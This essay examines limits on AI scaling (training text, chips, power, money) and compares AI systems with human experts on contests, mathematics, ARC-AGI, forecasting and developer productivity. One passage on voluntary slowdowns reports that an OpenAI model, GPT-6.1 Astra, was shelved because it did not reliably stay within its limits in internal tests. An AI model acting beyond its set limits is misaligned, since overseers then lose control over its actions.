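Extending a trend line assumes that developers can keep getting more of everything that produced it. A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with more text and compute, but not whether more will be available. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that web text grows by only about 3% a year. A developer who increases model size and data in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla paper recommends, needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for five times the compute. At these rates text must eventually run short, but there is disagreement about when that will happen and how much it will matter.

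### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of web text from the size of Google's index in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised). The index holds roughly 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that is some 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

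Much of this text is too poor to train on. From earlier filtering experiments, the team assumed that developers can use only 10–40% of it after removing duplicates. It also assumed that several passes over the remainder are worth three to five times as much as one. After both adjustments, the stock is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The team projected that a single training run would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

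A calculation gives a rough check on that date. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best amount of training data for a compute budget of C FLOP is √(20C/6) tokens. The largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining, the best amount of data would have been 41 trillion tokens. For that amount to be 400 trillion, a run would need about a hundred times the compute. If compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, developers would reach that size in mid-2028.

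Some disclosed training sets suggest slower growth than the 2.4 times a year that Villalobos and colleagues measured. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, according to the overview in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion for a more recent model. That is double the Llama 3 figure in about two years, or growth of 1.4 times a year. At 2.4 times a year, a training set of 32 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion by 2029, and at 1.4 times a year not before 2033. However, two models are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their figures, so the largest training sets may still be growing at the faster rate.

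Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate by Villalobos's team that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. One reason it was wrong is that the definition of quality changed, because researchers found that well-filtered web pages could be better training data than collections of books and encyclopaedias. Good text has also become easier to obtain. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the language model described in *Motif 3* (2026) came from a collection that Nvidia had made public.

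Social media and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of additional text, but they belong to rival companies, and training on private messages would be a grave breach of privacy. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that even using all of this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type all day, every day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

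The refitted Chinchilla formula suggests that running out of text would raise the loss only slightly. Limited data adds 0.069 to the loss with 1.7 trillion tokens, 0.024 with DeepSeek's 32 trillion, and 0.0095 with 400 trillion. Beyond that point, even unlimited text could lower the loss by no more than about 0.01. However, the formula was fitted on at most 500 billion tokens, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond its data. And if OpenAI's chief scientist is right that small reductions in loss near its minimum bring large gains in ability, even a reduction of 0.01 may improve ability a lot.

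### Training on the same text again

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on repeated text. One of their largest models made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained on 178 billion tokens in a single pass.

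Their formula assumes that text loses about a fifteenth of its value with every repetition. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the repeated text is worth as much as

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

fresh tokens, where the fitted constant R\* is about 15. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion good tokens, which is about a fifth of the indexed web. The last column of the table puts D′ into the data term of the refitted Chinchilla formula.

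| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth in fresh tokens (trillions) | Extra loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 800 | 659 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 | 0.006 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 | 0.006 |

Training a model on the same text four times is nearly as good as training it once on four times as much text. After about 16 passes, each further pass uses as much compute as the earlier ones but adds almost nothing to the model's performance.

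Later experiments showed that the formula overestimates the value of repeated text, which can even do harm. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. The formula can't represent this, because D′ can only grow with more passes. Lovelace and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. They then used each formula to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained both models. The model chosen with Muennighoff's formula had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.3 after seven passes. Theirs had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a lower perplexity, 17.7, after three.

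Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each run on repeated text with measured runs on fresh text, and avoided fitted formulas where they could. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new data. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Muennighoff's formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

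So developers who train small models on a great deal of text can also repeat that text more often. But loss was much higher when Chai and Xiong had a model go over one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next.

None of these models had more than 9 billion parameters, and most had under 1 billion. Four passes over the data look safe at every scale anyone has tested. Villalobos's estimate of 400 trillion tokens already includes a gain of that size.

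### Scarce text and plentiful compute

Chinchilla's advice is meant for developers whose main limit is compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* distinguishes this case from those in which text or model size is the limit, and examines how far additional compute can lower the loss when the amount of text is fixed. The slowrun benchmark, described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), is a contest on this question in which everyone gets the same 100 million tokens and essentially unlimited compute.

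Kim and colleagues studied the same problem with 200 million tokens. With the usual training recipe, adding passes or parameters first lowered the loss and then raised it. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, an old technique that makes memorising harder by continually pulling every parameter towards zero. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, loss fell steadily even for models 140 times larger than Chinchilla's rule would allow.

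Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better still. Kim's team extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size and estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. A developer doesn't have to run all those models afterwards, since a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the gain.

If the amount of text used for training grows 2.2 times a year, a 5.17-fold saving postpones the shortage by about two years. But the experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth as much text as DeepSeek's training set, and the claim that the saving persists at larger scales is an extrapolation. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70% but gave worse results when the model saw each text only once, so it helps only developers who are really short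 of text.

A different kind of model might tolerate more repetition of its training data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when data is limited, diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in many different orders, outperform ordinary next-token models. If leading developers had to switch to diffusion models, they would be going beyond the known methods on which Altman's optimism rests.

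### Filtering, rewriting and generating text

Developers can also try to get more out of each page. In the largest experiment of this kind, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2026) made 23 versions of a web collection by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on these versions and fitted a scaling law to each version.

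Cleaning the training text changed every constant in the scaling law, including the exponents, so the compute saved can grow with scale. Removing exact duplicates cut the text by 17% and was projected to cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. The best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions of the text, so Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter looks specific to one collection of text.

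The factor of 100 is somewhat suspect. The study's runs used at most about 10²² FLOP, and the projections go far beyond that. The fit for the collection without exact duplicates also has an irreducible loss of 0.05, which would mean that web text is almost perfectly predictable, whereas the refitted Chinchilla value is 1.82. A fit that gets the irreducible loss so wrong can't be trusted for distant projections. Ardalani and colleagues themselves warn against choosing text based on small runs, because the curves often cross and the best collection for small models can be worse for large ones.

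Text written by language models is the only source of training text that grows as fast as compute. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build most open training sets.

The best-known danger is model collapse. A model trained on the output of an earlier model loses the rarer parts of human writing, and the loss builds up over generations. Suppose an idea occurs in one document in 1,000, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents that the last one wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 contains the idea, in which case no later model can learn it. Common ideas survive, so the text becomes more and more uniform.

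Collapse requires each generation to train only on the previous one's output. If the original human documents stay in the training data, so do their rare ideas, and the studies that Villalobos and colleagues review found that mixing human and model-written text reduces the problem. Ardalani and colleagues found that a mixture of natural and rewritten text consistently did better than either alone. Collapse is therefore a weak argument against adding model-written text to human text, though it is a good argument against replacing human text.

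Adding synthetic text has so far brought modest gains. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Training on the originals and rephrasings together was as effective as training on 1.48 times as much real text, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 versions. Lengthening each document by inserting written-out reasoning between its parts instead raised the gain to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off. At the growth rate above, those gains would cover about six and nine months of growth, respectively.

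Even this may be too favourable, because the Llama model that did the rephrasing was trained on some 15 trillion tokens and could have added knowledge that wasn't in the experiment's 200 million. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain. A leading developer has no model with that kind of extra knowledge to draw on, since its own best model has already been trained on the same web text.

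Generated text works best as training data where a program can check it. A model can write a million solutions to mathematics problems and train on those left after a program discards the wrong ones. The checker adds information the model did not have. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing only against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from generated geometry problems alone. Villalobos's team considers it less clear whether this carries over to ordinary prose, which has no such checker. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress in history or law more than in mathematics and programming, where models have already improved fastest.

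### Chips, power and money

Compute has grown because developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer and buy better chips. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined how electric power, chip manufacturing, data and delays in passing signals between chips could limit further growth. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* came to a similar conclusion about investment, hardware and energy in 2025.

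So far the physical build-up has kept pace. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, cost about $35 billion and has the computing capacity of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundred days of training would use 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is five times Grok 4's total, or what the fivefold trend would have required by mid-2026. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has trained a model with that much compute.

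The next steps are harder, because the supplies are growing more slowly than the training runs that depend on them.

- **Chips.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the largest run grows fivefold, the share of new chips it needs doubles every year. A run that took 5% of them would need all of them in a little over four years, unless developers trained for longer.
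- **Power.** The record for a single data centre doubles every ten months, or 2.3 times a year, and chips do about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. Together they raise the computing power of the largest site by about 3.2 times a year.
- **Money.** The cost of training a leading model rises 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, as Tom's Hardware reported. Here too the share that the largest run takes would have to double every year.

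Chip supply can still jump in the short term. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026 and reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s, almost three times what New Carlisle holds. But not everyone can buy TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. If the Huawei site grew 3.2 times a year, it would take more than two years to reach Colossus 2's current capacity.

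### How many more years

Construction plans are the best evidence about the near future, and Epoch AI's analysis of the largest data centers runs through 2028. Two more years of growth at 3.2 times a year would make the biggest one about ten times as powerful. That is enough for training compute to grow fivefold a year for a year and a half, or fourfold a year for a little longer. To keep training compute growing at its old rate through 2028, developers would have to train for longer, link several sites or use lower-precision arithmetic.

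Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 leaves more room for growth. The table shows when a training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, starting from the 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that New Carlisle could deliver.

| Growth in training compute per year | Years needed from late 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.7 | 2029 |
| 4 times | 3.2 | Early 2030 |
| 3.2 times (trend of the largest site) | 3.8 | Late 2030 |
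| 1.6 times | 9.4 | 2036 |

Epoch AI's forecast has held up well, since even the slowest of the current trends reaches the forecast level by the end of 2030. But on the same numbers, growth of four or five times a year would pass what Epoch AI thought feasible in only about three years.

Text would run short sooner. By Chinchilla's rule, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, twice the usable stock. Developers who train smaller models on more text would run short about a year earlier. The savings from weight decay and generated text could close this twofold gap if they hold at a scale millions of times larger than that of the experiments, which used 200 million tokens.

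Money is the most likely reason for growth to slow around 2030. At New Carlisle's price of $32 billion per gigawatt, a site that kept doubling in power every ten months for three years would reach 13 gigawatts and cost over $400 billion. Epoch AI, using an older and slower trend, expected the leading site of 2030 to need 9 gigawatts. If the four companies' spending grew by 77% every year, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of annual US output. Investors might fund that if AI revenue grew to match. Otherwise, growth would have to come mostly from better chips.

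The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* works out that second case. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with natural text running out at about the same time. The post's figures imply that this slowdown is measured on a logarithmic axis, so compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. The scaling that took six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. A tenfold increase in compute, which now takes about 17 months, would take four to six years.

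The scaling law would still hold in that case. Loss would fall along the same curve, but developers would move along it more slowly, and better algorithms could make up some of the difference. The post's forecast is much gloomier because it adds that reasoning training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. The reinforcement-learning experiments partly support this, at least for mathematics. If so, a slowdown in pretraining would eventually slow everything built on it.

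### Slowing down by choice

Epoch AI listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend. In 2026, developers interrupted that growth for a different reason when they held back their own models over safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, and it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

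Pauses of this length are hardly visible in a trend. When compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by about 6% in two weeks and by a factor of 1.5 in three months. In November, OpenAI still shared the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A longer pause, or an agreed limit on loss like the one OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, would flatten the curves much more visibly.

Someone looking only at released models could easily mistake such a flat stretch for a technical limit, because shelved models are missing from the benchmark record and may be better than anything in it. The inputs are better evidence of the cause. If developers are holding back, they will keep buying chips and building data centres, or leave the ones they have idle, and scores should jump once they resume. If they have run out of text, they will be using more compute on each model and getting less improvement than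 the scaling law predicts. If the money has run out, chip orders will fall months before the effect appears in any model.

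## Tests that compare systems with people

Altman's claim that AI systems are "smarter than people in many ways" is about systems that already exist, so it doesn't depend on how long supplies of text, chips and money last. Whether it is true depends on which people he means. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a collection of exams, in 2020, they estimated that experts would score about 90%, while online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in 2022, far above the workers and far below the estimate for experts.

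The result of such a comparison also depends on the range of tasks and on the resources each side may use. OpenAI's agents had about a hundred years of combined running time for the Navier–Stokes problem, longer than any mathematician could work on it.

### Contests

Contests provide some of the best human baselines because the contestants are skilled, want to win, and all have the same problems and time limit. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for high-school students, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, while five students scored 42. Two months later, at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in the five hours allowed, and the best human team solved 11.

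The programming site AtCoder held a final that summer in which entrants had ten hours to keep improving their answers to one optimisation problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's entry came second, ahead of the other invited finalists.

Within about three months, AI systems did worse than the five best students, better than the best student team, and slightly worse than the best programmer. The contests gave people and systems the same amount of time but didn't limit the systems' compute. Newer models have since worked on problems that nobody had solved.

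### Open mathematical problems

For an open problem, the comparison group is everyone who has tried to solve it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists, with dates, results that people obtained with AI during the year. The table shows some of the best-known results and the kind of check that supports each one.

| Month (2026) | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Anthropic reports an independent, slightly weaker disproof |
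| July | Claude helps find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | The example is explicit, so anyone can test it |
| September | OpenAI solves a version of the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI's own formal proof |
| October | OpenAI's model proves a "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis | Independent formal proofs by outsiders |
| November | Claude helps solve Navier–Stokes with no outside force on the fluid | A formal proof, with one numerical part unreleased at first |
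| November | Claude helps prove the Riemann hypothesis | Outside groups certify both the statement and the formal proof |

The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is the easiest of these to check. The conjecture said that a polynomial map never sends two different points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near a point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample, a three-dimensional map of degree 7. Checking it means calculating the determinant, which a computer algebra program can do, and confirming that two different points land in the same place.

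Most of the other results are long arguments, which mathematicians check with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier steps. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

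Lean doesn't check whether the theorem it verifies is the one people care about. OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts included a group of results on the Calderón problem, the problem of whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine its conductivity inside. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published Lean proof in this group covers a *non*-uniqueness result for one class of materials, not the uniqueness theorem for another class. A reader who saw only that a Lean proof existed could easily mistake which result it proves. The same paper lists people outside OpenAI who have formalised October results, including Alex Kontorovich, who proved in Lean the part of the quasi-Riemann result that concerns the zeta function. For much of the release, the manuscripts are still the only evidence.

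### How well the Riemann proof has been checked

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros, apart from a simple known set, have real part 1/2. October's quasi-Riemann result ruled out zeros in only part of the region where they might have been.

In August, Claude tried to settle the hypothesis but instead produced a related result about the zeros, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

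The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematical library, issued a joint statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Volunteers had run several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. They checked an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

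Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, all 175,187 modules compiled, and two comparison tools confirmed that the five main theorems matched the intended statements. A few other checks were still running on 22 November. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not the wider families of functions to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

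Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one on 26 November and found no errors. The result could be wrong only if separately written programs all missed the same mistake or several people misread a short and very well-known statement, and both are very unlikely.

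People have checked the proof much more thoroughly than they have understood it. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* notes that no mathematician had read the proof in full when Anthropic released the short versions. The second version of Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long and still had gaps. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters he found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

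### What the mathematics says about people and machines

This result compares a mathematician using Claude, rather than Claude alone, with mathematicians working without it, although Claude's share of the work was clearly very large. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. According to his account in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He says he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

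Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shown it months earlier to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds up, at least one person could do what Claude and Alpöge did, and AI's advantage on this problem would be mainly speed.

Speed is easier to compare in the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began translating its proof into Lean in 2024 with a grant for several years of work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the project in eleven days, with about 14 million lines of code. Claude built on earlier work by Buzzard's project and the Lean community, and its code is harder to maintain than a shorter version would be. Even so, these differences cannot fully account for the gap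 between several years and eleven days.

Sernau's work on the Riemann proof suggests that proofs can be very long partly because of how the first version was produced. A volunteer project that deleted unused code could remove only about 8% of the original. Sernau and Claude unrolled the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications throughout, and repackaged it, replacing some parts with different arguments. In a single unverified comment to ITHome's readers, another developer said he had finished about 70% of his own short version using one agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan. This suggests that at least the shortening didn't require Anthropic's budget.

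All this evidence consists of successes, which are what developers naturally publish. It is strong evidence that AI systems can do things at or beyond the limit of human mathematics, but without a failure rate, we can't reliably estimate how often they will succeed on the next problem.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Unlike mathematics, persuasion has no answers that a program can check. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

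This test is better evidence than most such comparisons because it compared the system with experts and measured actual donations rather than answers on a questionnaire. It still measures influence on listeners, which can come from a good or a misleading argument. Whether being persuasive counts as being "smarter" is partly a matter of taste, though most people would call a human champion debater clever.

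In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its ForecastBench test showing that systems were catching up with the best human forecasters. The answers to forecasting questions can't have leaked into the training data, because the events haven't happened yet. The institute used a Brier score on which lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, already better than the general public.

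Using a straight-line extrapolation, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The models behind the 2025 result are now several generations old, so that result supports the claim that models forecast better than the public but leaves open how they compare with superforecasters.

### ARC-AGI and the vanishing gap

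For several years, the ARC-AGI tests were the standard evidence that AI lacked something people have. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, so memorising the internet should help little.

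People do worse on the ARC puzzles than the test's reputation suggests. LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the original public puzzles. They averaged about 64% on the harder set, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on a different, partly hidden set, at $0.52 per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified that result.

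ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. At least two people had solved each of its puzzles within two attempts. The average test-taker scored about 60%, while reasoning models scored in single digits. Within a year, Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The third version, from March 2026, replaced puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People solved all of the games, and the best model at the time scored 0.5%. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

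*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness on the same day in September. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, returns the model's moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The other used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

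The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing models with one another. There is a case for testing the whole product when comparing models with people, because a person has a working memory and the product may include software that does a similar job. But the gap of 37 points shows that the ability to learn a new game depends heavily on help from outside the model. Whichever figure is used, ARC-AGI-3 could no longer be cited by the autumn as proof of a basic human advantage, as it might have been in the spring.

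### Where strong models still do badly

At the end of November 2026, Mowshowitz still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. He quotes an experiment by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and had them continue it. She found that they wrote better when she asked them to *predict* the next scene than when she asked them to write it, because the second request brought out their usual mannerisms. If so, some of the weakness comes from post-training, and the base model can write better than the product. But this is one reader's judgment, with no blind comparison against human writers, and others praised the prose of Google's new Gemini Neon.

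Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is very good at recognising who wrote a text but poor at judging its own accuracy, which sounds like a much easier task. When it guesses an author and puts its confidence at 25% or more, it is right 87% of the time. The evaluation-design and philosophy tasks that METR used in November belong in the same group. Quality is a matter of judgment in all of these tasks, unlike in the trivial puzzles that chatbots used to fail.

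*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to map this unevenness. It defines AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for visual processing. It got 0 for storing new long-term memories because it couldn't keep what it learned from one conversation to the next.

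The score of 57 is out of date, and GPT-6 Astra's games suggest that newer models would score higher. The profile of scores across the ten abilities is more useful than the total, which weights them equally by convention. Each ability is also capped at 10 points, so the framework can show where systems fall short of an adult but not how far they exceed one. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already had 10.

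### Faults in the human side of the comparison

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure the difference between people and AI.

Small samples make the average human score imprecise. If researchers test ten people whose scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error on that average is about plus or minus 14 points, which is wider than the gap between many rival models. Unpaid volunteers who lose interest halfway make the average too low, and nobody can correct for that afterwards.

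The way researchers summarize human results can affect the score more than their choice of people to test. Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each person has a 30% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is 85%. A researcher who counts the puzzles that at least two people solved would then report a human score of 85%, while one who averages the individual scores would report 30%. ARC-AGI's 100% human score counts puzzles in the first way, so a model that scores 77% is below the panel's score but above that of the typical person in it.

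The time limit can determine whether AI agents or people score higher on a test. In METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents of 2026 would do far better, but a single score at a single budget still can't show how the comparison changes with spending. METR's *Notes* includes a survey by Tom Cunningham of ways to measure this.

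Tests written for people also rely on facts about people. Someone who passes a difficult programming test can usually do other things that programmers do, because the same years of practice taught both. Researchers have to show that this link holds for a model. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' fixes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the maintainers also had to be willing to keep it in their projects.

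### Which reading holds

As of late 2026, the tests support a fairly strong version of Altman's sentence. Leading systems outperform experts on many specific tasks, and they have helped settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. These results are mostly on tasks where someone can check the answer, although persuasion is an important exception.

The systems in these tests still do worse than people on tasks that require taste or judging their own reliability, so the tests don't show that AI is smarter than people across the board. They also don't show that AI is better at equal cost, because hardly any of the comparisons include what both sides spent.

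Altman wrote the sentence in June 2025, before any of the contest results described here and almost a year before the first of the famous open problems was solved. If the sentence is read as comparing systems with experts, it went somewhat beyond the evidence available then, but later results support it.

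## Studies of real work

In a contest or an exam, someone has already written the question, gathered the material and decided what counts as a right answer. At work, people do much of this themselves, so a system that beats experts on tests may save them less time than expected. Researchers study this with randomised trials, graded samples of professional work, and company records. Trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, but developers release new models before the results appear. Company records are larger and more current, but they don't show what the company would have produced without AI.

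### Randomised trials

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

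The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The slowdown is no longer a guide to AI's current effect, since the study used older tools and people who knew their code unusually well. The misjudgment still matters, because much of the other evidence on productivity consists of people's own estimates.

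METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the time taken on tasks by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

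By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

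Other problems were harder to correct for. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the speedup and were only very weak evidence of its size. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which researchers choose the tasks.

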